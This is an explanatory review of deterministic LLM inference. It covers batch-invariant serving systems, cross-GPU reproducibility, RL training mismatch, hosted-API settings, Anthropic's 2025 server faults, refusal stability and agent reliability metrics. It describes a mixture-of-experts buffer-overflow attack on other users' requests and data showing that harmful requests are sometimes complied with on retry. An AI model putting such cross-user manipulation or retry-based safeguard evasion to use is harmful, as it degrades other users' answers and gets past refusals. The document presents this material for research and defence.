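Both modes slow down every request on the server, including those that don't need to be repeatable. Gond and colleagues found that a server generated 845 tokens a second with ten ordinary requests and 931 with eleven. When the eleventh request had to be deterministic, SGLang moved all eleven to the slower kernels and the total fell to 415.

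Their own system, LLM-42, makes only selected requests deterministic by checking them afterwards:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens with the normal fast kernels, in whatever batch it happens to have.
2. The same model processes those tokens again in a pass of fixed size. The size never changes, so neither does the order of addition.
3. If the second pass agrees with every token, the server releases them. If not, it releases the tokens before the first disagreement, takes the second pass's choice at that point and discards the rest.
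4. The server replaces the cache entries from the fast run with those from the second pass, because they could differ slightly even where the tokens agree. It then continues generating from there.

Checking tokens is much faster than generating them, because the model can process many known tokens at once but has to produce new ones one at a time. More than half of the requests never needed a correction. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens a second, close to the 931 of the normal mode. But each check briefly pauses all the other requests.

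CoRun, the system of Zhao and colleagues, leaves most kernels unchanged and controls the batch size instead. Most standard kernels give a request the same result at any position in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches padded with dummy entries to a fixed size, such as 256. For one step with 32 requests, normal vLLM took 19.4 milliseconds, CoRun 32.6 and vLLM's batch-invariant mode 88.4. Padding suits large offline jobs, where real requests fill most of the batch. With only one active request, CoRun was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode when it padded the batch to more than 64 entries.

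Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The answers vary because the serving software picks a different kernel, or different settings for it, as the batch changes. Detent finds the few values that drive these choices and fixes them before the server starts. It also tunes them to the expected traffic, which took 10 to 19 minutes per workload with the usual time limit. If the traffic differs from what was expected, the server still gives repeatable answers but may slow down. In the worst case, a server tuned for short chats took 4.17 times as long to process long documents as it did with the right settings.

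None of these methods was designed to make answers match when the number of GPUs changes. Large models run on several GPUs at once, and in a common arrangement called tensor parallelism, each GPU adds up its share of a sum before the GPUs combine their results. If every result is rounded to three significant figures, one GPU adding 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right gets 1,000, while two GPUs that take a pair each get 1,010. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) solved this by always adding in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, so that the numbers are grouped the same way on one GPU or eight.

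They tested Qwen3-8B on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with fixed seeds, four different numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. Normal software gave 12 different answers to each problem, one for every combination. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced this to an average of 7.9, and adding the fixed tree reduced it to 1.

### What repeatable answers cost

The table compares each method with the normal mode of the same serving software. Where a source reports lost throughput, the table gives how much longer the same work would take. For example, with a 36 percent loss, the work would take 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.6, times as long.

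| Method | Time relative to normal mode | Model and hardware | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels in vLLM | 1.6× | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | Thinking Machines |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.2–1.6× | Qwen3-8B, one H200 | LMSYS |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.3–1.6× for offline jobs | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 PCIe | Gond and colleagues |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.6–6.3× per token | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | Xin and colleagues |
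| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | up to 3.8× | Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3 | Zhao and colleagues |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 2.8–10.3× per token | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | Xin and colleagues |
| LLM-42, with 2 percent of requests deterministic | 1.03× | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 PCIe | Gond and colleagues |
| Batch-invariant kernels plus the fixed tree | 1.2–1.6× | Qwen3-8B, four H20s | Zhang and colleagues |
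| Detent | 1.0–1.2× per token | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | Xin and colleagues |

The workloads differ, so small differences between rows mean little. For example, LMSYS compares its average slowdown of 34 percent with Thinking Machines' 62 percent, but the two teams timed different workloads.

Load greatly affects the delay, because requests queue when they arrive faster than a slow server can handle them. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode raised the median response time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds at 12 requests a second, and from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds at 18. Some of the highest figures from Xin and colleagues also come from servers whose queues kept growing. When they gave each system only as much traffic as it could handle, the SGLang and vLLM modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases they describe.

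Xin and colleagues also moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang to compare it with Detent. LLM-42's median response time was 15 to 20 percent longer than Detent's, even though it made only 2 percent of requests deterministic and Detent made all of them deterministic. LLM-42 did slightly better on offline jobs with long documents when at most a fifth of the requests had to be deterministic. Xin and colleagues may have tuned LLM-42 less carefully than their own system, but in live-traffic tests their version ran within about 1 percent of the original's speed.

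If Detent's figures hold up elsewhere, most of the early slowdown came from unoptimised kernels rather than determinism itself. The slowdown would then be a weak reason for a company to refuse repeatable answers on its own servers. Customers of a hosted service would still depend on the provider to turn on deterministic mode.

### What can still change the answer

Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical outputs only if the model, hardware, software version, number format and number of GPUs all stay the same. Detent's guarantee also requires the same tuned settings. When Xin and colleagues used different settings for a quiet server and a busy one, some of the outputs changed.

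Different types of GPU may use different kernels and internal arithmetic, which is why some of Suzuki's medical-device verdicts changed when the pipeline moved to another type. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) wrote matrix-multiplication kernels that use standard 32-bit arithmetic and add numbers in an order that depends only on the shape of the matrices. The outputs of the model's linear layers (multiplications by learned matrices) were bitwise identical on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, and the software ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier solution. A complete answer would match only if attention and normalisation also gave the same results on each GPU.

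Prefix caching can make identical requests get different answers even on a single machine. To save time, a server keeps its cache entries for text it has already processed, such as a system prompt or the earlier turns of a conversation. Whether it reuses those entries or recomputes them depends on what it handled recently. If it processes 100 tokens as a prompt and then generates 50 more, it may group the sums differently than if it processes all 150 together.

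*Quantization's 75% Output Divergence Threatens LLM Trust* (Voss, 2026) reports Aditi Patodiya's experiment on caching, submitted to the journal IEEE Access in September 2026. In 80 agent tasks of several turns each, caching changed the course of 36.2 percent of runs when the model used 16-bit numbers and 75.0 percent when it used 4-bit numbers. With caching switched off, repeated runs were identical. Eighty tasks are too few to give a general rate, and the article is a news report that gives little detail about the tasks. The finding fits the mechanism, though, and operators could easily miss the problem because serving software doesn't normally report what is in the cache.

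Detent and SGLang's deterministic mode both gave identical results without turning off the cache, even when Xin and colleagues varied how much of a prompt came from it. LLM-42 can't reuse cached text between requests or between turns of a conversation, because it adds numbers in a different order for prompts than for generated tokens.

Quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time, makes rounding coarser, so a small numerical difference is more likely to change a token. Some 8-bit schemes also rescale the numbers before rounding by a factor that depends on the whole batch, so the contents of one person's request can affect the rounding in another's. Xin and colleagues say that batch-invariant 8-bit serving needs a separate factor for each token or one set in advance. vLLM's list of tested models includes several quantized ones but doesn't cover every scheme.

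SGLang's deterministic mode can also fail when requests in the same batch use different sampling methods. Xin and colleagues tested it with seeded sampling while one other request in the batch used a different method, and the seeded output changed in all 20 tests. The output was repeatable only when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling.

### Matching the numbers in training and sampling

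Batch-invariant kernels turned out to help with training as well. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a simple version, the adjustment for an answer *a* is proportional to

*R*(*a*) · ∇ log *π*(*a*)

Here *R*(*a*) is the answer's score, *π*(*a*) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and ∇ stands for the direction of change in the learned numbers that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The method assumes that the model in the formula is the one that wrote the answer.

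In practice, fast serving software generates the answers and separate training software computes the adjustment. Both use the same learned numbers but add in different orders, so they compute slightly different probabilities. Xin and colleagues found that the two programs agreed exactly on between 1.0 and 47.7 percent of tokens in normal use. The model therefore learns from answers that a slightly different model generated, which can make training unstable.

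One remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each adjustment by the ratio of the two probabilities. If the serving software gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the training software gives it 0.45, the weight is 0.9. The alternative is to make both programs add numbers in the same order, so that every ratio is exactly 1.

Thinking Machines tried importance weighting and matching arithmetic while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. The score collapsed partway through without any correction, but stayed stable with either method. Identical arithmetic was therefore sufficient to prevent the collapse but not necessary.

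Two later experiments tested matching arithmetic but did not compare it with importance weighting. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K. The model got 60 percent of answers correct with normal software, 68 percent with batch-invariant kernels and 73 percent when the two programs matched exactly. Xin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a recipe already known to collapse. With normal software, accuracy on AIME problems fell from 29.2 to 8.5 percent between steps 299 and 500. With Detent, training stayed stable for all 600 steps but took 1.18 times as long per token. Both experiments used small models and few runs, and testing on a recipe chosen because it fails shows the benefit at its largest.

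Determinism also lets developers repeat a training run. LMSYS reports two reinforcement-learning runs with identical curves. If a model develops an unwanted behavior during training, its developers could rerun the training and look for the point where the behavior appeared. More stable training may also make a model learn a badly chosen goal more reliably, so stability does not by itself make the model safer.

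### Keeping other people's requests out of an answer

If the batch can change an answer, other people using the service at the same time can change it too. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) describes how an attacker could do this deliberately. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. In some designs, an expert accepts only a limited number of tokens from each batch. An attacker could send requests that fill up an expert, so that the model processes another user's tokens in the same batch differently. The paper demonstrates the attack in a small experimental setting, not on a commercial service.

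Rounding gives an attacker much less control. They can change the batch size by sending many requests, but they would find it hard to predict which near-tie will flip in someone else's answer, or in which direction. Accidental effects are more likely, such as the 33 mathematics answers that changed with the load.

Deterministic serving can rule out such effects. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in CoRun, neither the other requests in a batch nor their order of arrival can change a user's output. Like Hydari and Iqbal's, the proof proceeds token by token. CoRun runs each prompt alone, then runs every later step in a batch of the same size with random numbers specific to the request, so the order of addition and the random draws never change. They ran 32 prompts alone and then together on three models, and the tokens and their probabilities matched exactly. The test outputs were at most eight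 tokens long, so the guarantee rests mainly on the proof and on earlier checks of the individual kernels.

BlockLock, a system that Conde and colleagues mention, fixes the shape of the calculation for one chosen request so that the rest of the batch can't affect its result. A hospital or a court might want this for its own requests without the overhead of making everyone else's repeatable.

CoRun and Detent both assume that, apart from rounding, each answer depends only on its own request. This assumption fails for a model that limits how many tokens each expert can process, and for an 8-bit scheme that sets its scale from the whole batch. In both cases, other users' requests can affect the answer even when the order of addition is fixed. To prevent this, the developer would have to change how the model assigns tokens to experts or how it scales its numbers.

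## Observations of hosted models: what customers can reproduce

Most customers can't install batch-invariant kernels, because the model runs on the provider's servers. Their software sends requests to the provider through an API, and they control only the text of each request and a few settings. The provider can change the model's weights, the serving software and the chips without notice.

### The settings a customer can fix

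OpenAI added a seed setting to its API in 2023. If a customer keeps the seed and the rest of the request the same, OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes the outputs as "(mostly) deterministic". A response can also include a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration that produced it. OpenAI (2023) expected to update the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year, and warned of a small chance that answers would differ even when the fingerprint matched.

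The seed setting may be disappearing. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user noted that the Chat Completions interface marked it as deprecated and that the Responses interface had no such setting. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* recommends Responses for new projects. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, still treats the seed as a preview feature. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* offers only a "best effort" and warns that answers become less repeatable when the customer allows longer ones. Amazon Bedrock's Converse interface has no seed setting, according to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026).

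Customers can't always set the temperature either. OpenAI warns that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Suzuki tested 14 deployments of OpenAI, Claude and Gemini models, and could request temperature 0 and seed 0 only where the interface accepted them. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, also encountered an interface that prohibited deterministic settings. Customers who don't set the temperature may not know what it is. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) records calls to six hosted models in September 2026, and none of the providers' interfaces disclosed the default sampling settings.

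### Sending the same request again

In *Ich habe versucht, ein Sprachmodell dazu zu bringen, sich zu wiederholen* ("I tried to get a language model to repeat itself"), the software-testing consultancy trendig measured what these settings achieve. It asked the April 14, 2025 version of gpt-4.1-mini for three reasons why an unreliable software test might pass on a second attempt, sending the question 100 times under each of six combinations of settings. The table shows how many different answers came back.

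| Seed | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 100 |
| The same for every request | 30 | 26 |
| Different for every request | 27 | 100 |

At temperature 1, fixing the seed cut the number of different answers from 100 to 26, so the seed clearly works. At temperature 0 it made no real difference, as expected. The variation that remains in both columns probably comes from small shifts in the logits, which no API setting can prevent. The tester sent the requests one after another so that they wouldn't share a batch, but each could still have shared one with other customers' requests. The exact counts would change with another prompt or model.

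Differences in wording are often harmless, but Suzuki also found differences in verdicts. Each of the 14 deployments received the same 70 prompts about blood glucose meters five times a day on two consecutive days. One prompt asked whether a study had used at least two meters and taken at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. Of five runs, one answered that the study met the minimum because it had used ten meters. Another cited a different study in the same document and found too few measurements. The other three answered that they could not determine it. A reviewer who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to suspect that the runs disagreed.

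Averages are usually steadier than single answers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* describes repeated attempts to find identifying details in ten patients' notes, using Claude Sonnet at temperature 0. A combined score for missed details and false alarms (1 is perfect) stayed between 0.905 and 0.910, even though the researchers could not set a seed. This is reproducible enough for a hospital that wants to know how well the method works, but it may not be enough for a patient whose name appears in one run's output and not in another's.

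Zhu and Zhang needed much more repeatability and didn't get it. They wanted to use a language model as a measuring instrument to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems, and they set pass marks for its stability before they began. In one test the model ranked ten candidates, and rankings from byte-identical requests sent the next day had to agree with the first rankings at a level of 0.99, but agreement was 0.78. In a follow-up, repeats on the same day agreed no better (0.805) than repeats on different days (0.800), so nearly all of the disagreement comes from ordinary variation between requests rather than overnight updates. Four providers had similar results, with medians from 0.74 to 0.88. The system fingerprint did not help predict which answers would be stable.

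These figures overstate the problem for most users. Many of the candidates were almost exactly tied, so tiny numerical shifts could reorder them, and Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks created a worst case. They also ran a model on their own server with batch-invariant kernels. This reduced disagreement when the server had little traffic, but disagreement rose 8.4-fold under load. That result conflicts with tests by LMSYS and others, in which such kernels gave identical outputs at every load. Perhaps some part of Zhu and Zhang's server, such as its cache, still depended on the traffic.

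### Changes behind the model's name

Batch-invariant kernels make only the arithmetic reproducible. If the provider changes the model's weights or the text it receives, even a deterministic server will consistently compute a different answer.

The learned numbers behind a model name can change because many names are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. The response may not reveal the change. In the calls that *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* records, a request for "mistral-large-latest" returned the identifier "mistral-large-latest", which doesn't show the version used. A customer can often avoid such changes by requesting a dated version, which is known as pinning.

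OpenAI has promised that it "won't make changes that impact the outputs" of a pinned model. This seems to conflict with its warning about updates to the server configuration, unless the promise covers only the model's general behavior and not the exact wording of its outputs. Zhu and Zhang cite documentation from 2026 in which Anthropic more cautiously states that a fixed model identifier does not fix the behavior a customer observes.

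Pinning also stops working when the provider retires the version. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* relied on 320 outputs from two pinned OpenAI models, one from April 2025 and one from March 2026. If OpenAI withdraws those versions, nobody can send them the same requests again.

A provider can change the text a model receives without the customer's knowledge by editing the system prompt in its chat application, for example to make answers shorter or to add a rule about medical questions. Some services also add search results to that text. Perplexity's sonar model looks up information by default, so the same question may reach the model with different documents a week later. Someone who needs the same answer for years would have to keep a copy of an open-weight model, the exact text it receives, and the hardware and software that run it.

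### Trying to repeat published software research

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tested how well published results that depend on commercial models can be reproduced. Of 85 papers from two leading software-engineering conferences held in 2024, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. The researchers could run only five of the 18. They repeated each of these up to 30 times, with a budget of $500 per study, and compared the original figures with the range they obtained. They fully reproduced none, partly reproduced two and failed to reproduce three.

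Most of the failures had little to do with language models. Of the 18 papers, six had missing files, six had problems with the versions of other software they needed, five contained ordinary programming errors, and five relied on models that OpenAI had since retired. Some papers had more than one of these problems. Across all 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and eight identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". About half of the papers that had earned a badge for reusable materials no longer met its requirements a year later.

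The results from the five studies help separate random variation from other causes. One study tested how often GPT-4 correctly translated programs from Python into other languages, and reported 79.9 percent. In the repeats, 95 percent of the results fell between 45.6 and 55.3 percent. Random variation can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The paper didn't state which version of GPT-4 it used, so the repeats may have used a different one, or some other part of the setup may have differed.

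Random variation mattered more in a study of how well GPT-3.5 finds security flaws in code. In one configuration, the share of its warnings that were correct ranged from 50 to 82 percent over 30 runs. Angermeir and colleagues counted the published figure of 75.2 percent as reproducible because it falls inside this range. But a single run, or repeated runs on a deterministic server, would have given only one value and could have made the method look either useless or quite good.

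The sample is small and covers one provider and two conferences. The researchers also had to repair some of the code, which could have affected the results. They could not test OpenAI's promise about pinned models, because too few papers had pinned one. Still, bitwise reproducibility could not have helped with the 64 studies that never ran.

### Scoring company filings

Economists increasingly use language models to turn text into data, for example by rating the tone of a company's annual report. They then use the ratings in a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness In Large Language Models*, had models classify the sentiment of corporate filings and examined how variation in the outputs for identical requests affected regression results. They concluded that researchers should treat a model's output as a draw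 from a distribution rather than a fixed measurement.

A simple case shows why the variation matters. Suppose a company's share price rises by *b* for each extra point of positive tone, and the model's rating equals the true tone plus random noise that is independent of it. On average, the regression will estimate

*b* × Var(tone) / (Var(tone) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the tone has a variance of 1 and the noise 0.25, the estimate is 0.8*b*, so the effect looks a fifth smaller than it is. Asking the model five times about each filing and averaging the ratings cuts the variance of the noise to 0.05, and the estimate rises to about 0.95*b*. Fixing the seed on a deterministic server would instead freeze one set of noisy ratings. Everyone who repeated the study would get the same answer, and on average it would still be a fifth too small.

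Researchers disagree about how much this variation matters in practice. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, found in simulations that statistical conclusions in finance and accounting were "remarkably robust" to it. They therefore saw little risk that researchers could run a model repeatedly and report only the result they liked. But Kim shows that ratings from a single run can produce unstable estimates and effects that are statistically significant only by chance. Both can be right, because the harm depends on the size of the noise relative to the real differences between filings. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) also warns that even small variations can change the estimates, especially in small samples.

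Replacing one model with another can change results more than repeating a request to the same model. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had different models rate corporate texts on 13 measures, including sentiment, uncertainty and climate risk. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52. Switching models could change the size, statistical significance and direction of an estimated effect. A researcher whose pinned model has been retired may face a similar problem, although two versions from the same company may well agree more closely than models from competitors.

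One remedy is to have experts rate a sample of the texts and use their ratings to correct the regression. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* describes such a method, called design-based supervised learning, which can give valid estimates even if the model's errors are not random. The model doesn't have to give the same output each time it is run, but the experts' ratings must be correct.

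Better reporting would at least let readers judge the risk. Coqueret and colleagues propose a standard for articles and their accompanying data and code, with guidance for authors and for the editors who check those files. Zhu and Zhang want researchers to report the temperature, the seed, how precisely they could identify the model version, the model identifiers returned with the responses, and a measurement of how much repeated answers vary. A short pilot would supply that measurement, and Zhu and Zhang estimate that one using about 2 percent of their calls would have shown them in advance that they could not meet their own pass marks.

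### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers, although the models' names had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three separate faults in the company's servers.

The first began on August 5, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could handle inputs of up to a million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that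 a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. The share was much lower for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18 percent on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI.

The second fault came from a configuration error on August 25 in servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

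The third had a longer history. Anthropic's models calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the software into instructions for the TPU, converted some operations to 32 bits. Two parts of the program could therefore rank different tokens highest, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024, when its servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, where greedy decoding is supposed to choose it. Its engineers added a workaround.

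In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed another bug, in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens. The routine sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it failed could also depend on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It did not report what share of requests was affected by this bug or by the corrupted output.

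The three faults overlapped, and each caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports looked random to users and engineers. Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they often couldn't examine the requests that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic.

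### What identical outputs would have revealed

Bitwise reproducibility would not have prevented any of these faults, because a deterministic server with the wrong configuration inserts the same Thai word into the same answer every time. But it could have made the faults easier to find, some more than others.

The routing error is the clearest case. Suppose Anthropic had saved the correct answers to some test prompts and regularly sent those prompts through the same routing system as its customers' requests. If correct servers always gave identical answers, a single mismatch would have been a reason to investigate. Without that reproducibility, engineers would have seen mismatches every day and learned to ignore them. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, about 370 independent test requests would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one misrouted request. At 16 percent, 18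 would have been enough. The test would have worked only if the requests came from many separate connections, because routing was sticky, and if the wrong servers answered the chosen prompts differently.

The same comparison could have caught the corrupted output, but it would also have raised false alarms. The fault came from a change meant to make the servers faster, and such changes often alter the order in which numbers are added. Engineers would therefore expect some answers to change and would have to work out which changes were harmful. Anthropic also runs Claude on three kinds of chip, each of which would probably need its own reference answers. A simple test for unexpected characters would have taken less work, and Anthropic has since added one.

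Reproducibility would have helped most in diagnosing the third fault, in which the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. If the result hadn't depended on the batch or on neighboring operations, a prompt that failed once would have kept failing while engineers looked for the reason. The batch-invariant kernels that Thinking Machines released that September would not have fixed the bug, because it was in the step that selects a token and the kernels cover only the calculations before that step. Anthropic replaced the approximate routine with an exact one, accepted a small loss of speed, and decided to run its quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

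## Repeated-run experiments: how stable refusals and agent behaviour are

Server faults changed answers at Anthropic, but results can also vary when servers work properly. A model may refuse a dangerous request on one run and help with it on the next, and an agent may handle a refund correctly once and get it wrong the second time. Researchers measure this variation by running the same tests repeatedly. Several of their scores are higher when a model's results are more consistent, so a model that makes the same mistake every time can score well.

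### Twenty answers to each harmful request

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections for testing refusals. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each temperature (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Larsen counted a flip if the labels for a request were not all the same.

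| Model | Requests with a flip at temperature 0 | At temperature 1 | Over all 20 runs | Share of answers that refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 92.5% |

The seed has no effect at temperature zero, so something else caused the flips in the first column. Larsen ran the models on vLLM without deterministic settings, and small rounding differences probably changed some answers. At temperature zero, Llama gave five byte-identical answers to 73.4 percent of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for 17.6 percent.

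At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero came from the judge, which gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests where the model's five answers were identical. The exact flip rates also depend on the choice of judge. With a second judge, Llama's rate was 32 percent of requests instead of 27.3 percent.

Many flips were only between refusal and partial help. If partial help counts as a refusal, the average flip rate falls from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. Stability also varied by topic. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. By that standard, 89 percent of the 112 requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen's explanation is that models are inconsistent when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. Such inconsistency is less worrying for requests to reproduce song lyrics than it would be for requests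 about weapons.

### What agreement with the majority leaves out

Safety tests often send each prompt only once. To see how much this matters, Larsen randomly picked one of Llama's 20 answers to each request and compared its label with the most common label among the 20. The two matched 92.5 percent of the time. Within the five runs at a single temperature, they matched 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. Larsen therefore considers one run per request enough at temperature 0, but recommends three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

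These percentages measure agreement between a model's answers, so a model can score well while doing harm. If it refuses a request 16 times and complies 4 times, a randomly chosen answer matches the majority 80 percent of the time. The figure is the same if it refuses 4 times and complies 16 times. On a bitwise reproducible server, a model that complied with every request would score 100 percent.

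The majority label can also hide compliant answers. In 20 runs, one request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 compliant ones, yet it counts as refused. To estimate how much harm a model will do, a tester needs the compliance rate rather than the majority label.

Larsen also advises operators to use lower temperatures where safety is critical, because decisions are more consistent at those temperatures. But the study doesn't show that lower temperatures make answers safer. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent, possibly because some answers were too incoherent to help anyone, as Larsen suggests.

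Differences between the models also show that the most stable model is not necessarily the safest. Gemma was the most stable but refused least often. About 7 percent of its answers complied fully, compared with about 1 percent for Qwen 3, which flipped most often. Four models are too few to establish a trend.

The advice is more useful against attackers who simply repeat a request. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, the model complied at least once in 20 answers. The median compliance rate among these was one half, so an attacker could expect to need two attempts. Greedy decoding would stop exact retries from working on requests that the model usually refuses, but it may make the model give the harmful answer every time on requests where it usually complies, as the earlier calculation with elicitation probabilities showed. An operator who lowers the temperature should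 therefore check whether the model now refuses or complies with the requests on which its answers used to vary.

### The case against deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues argue for the opposite policy. They claim in their title that deterministic inference "kills", and they call variation the heartbeat of artificial cognition. They back these slogans with four experimental claims, some better supported than others.

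Models that look perfectly reliable on a standard prompt reportedly often fail when the prompt is paraphrased, reordered or noisy. This is a good reason to test many wordings, but it has little to do with determinism, because a tester could find the same failures by sending the altered prompts to a deterministic server.

Joshi and colleagues found that reasoning methods that need variety work much worse when the model always follows the same path. One such method is self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several solutions from the same model and so gains nothing when the answers are identical.

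They also found that some abilities that appear suddenly as models grow don't show up under greedy decoding. This could happen if, for example, a task has one right and one wrong answer, and the chance of the right one rises from 5 percent in a small model to 45 percent in a large one. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely answer, so it would fail at both sizes and hide the progress. But if the chance rose from 45 to 55 percent, greedy decoding would go from always failing to always succeeding, making a modest improvement look like a large one.

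The fourth claim is that deterministic tests underestimate rare dangerous answers. This is right only if customers use the model with sampling. Even then, deterministic tests do not always underestimate average harm. In Larsen's experiment, greedy tests would have overstated the compliance of a service running at temperature 1.

The best reply to the whole argument is that determinism does not require greedy decoding. Joshi and colleagues define bitwise determinism as requiring "no sampling", but a server can sample and still be bitwise reproducible. SGLang's deterministic mode does this when each request carries its own seed. A tester could send a prompt with 1,000 different seeds, count the dangerous answers, and replay any of them exactly. Self-consistency would work just as well with 40 recorded seeds. The objections therefore apply to greedy decoding and single-run tests.

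Joshi and colleagues would prefer developers to aim for "distributional reproducibility", meaning that each kind of answer keeps the same frequency, and "semantic stability", meaning that the wording may vary but the meaning and the safety limits do not. For a chatbot, these goals are more useful than identical wording, and a seeded, deterministic server can also meet them.

### Agents that attempt the same task again

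Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer, and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the remaining 26.

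Their twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The four consistency metrics measure whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take those actions in the same order, and cost about the same. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is, as before, the share of runs that succeed. With three runs per task, a task scores 1 if all three have the same outcome and 0.11 otherwise. An earlier version of the formula gave every task with mixed results a zero. Readers noticed the error, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes the correction.

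The score tends to be too high when there are few runs. An agent whose success depended on a coin toss would score close to 0 over thousands of runs, but would average 0.33 over three, because all three runs would have the same outcome by chance a quarter of the time.

The scores below come from three of the tracker's pages: *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The fourth column is calculated from the other figures.

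| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results, out of 26 | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 | 0.936 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 | 0.949 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 | 0.359 |

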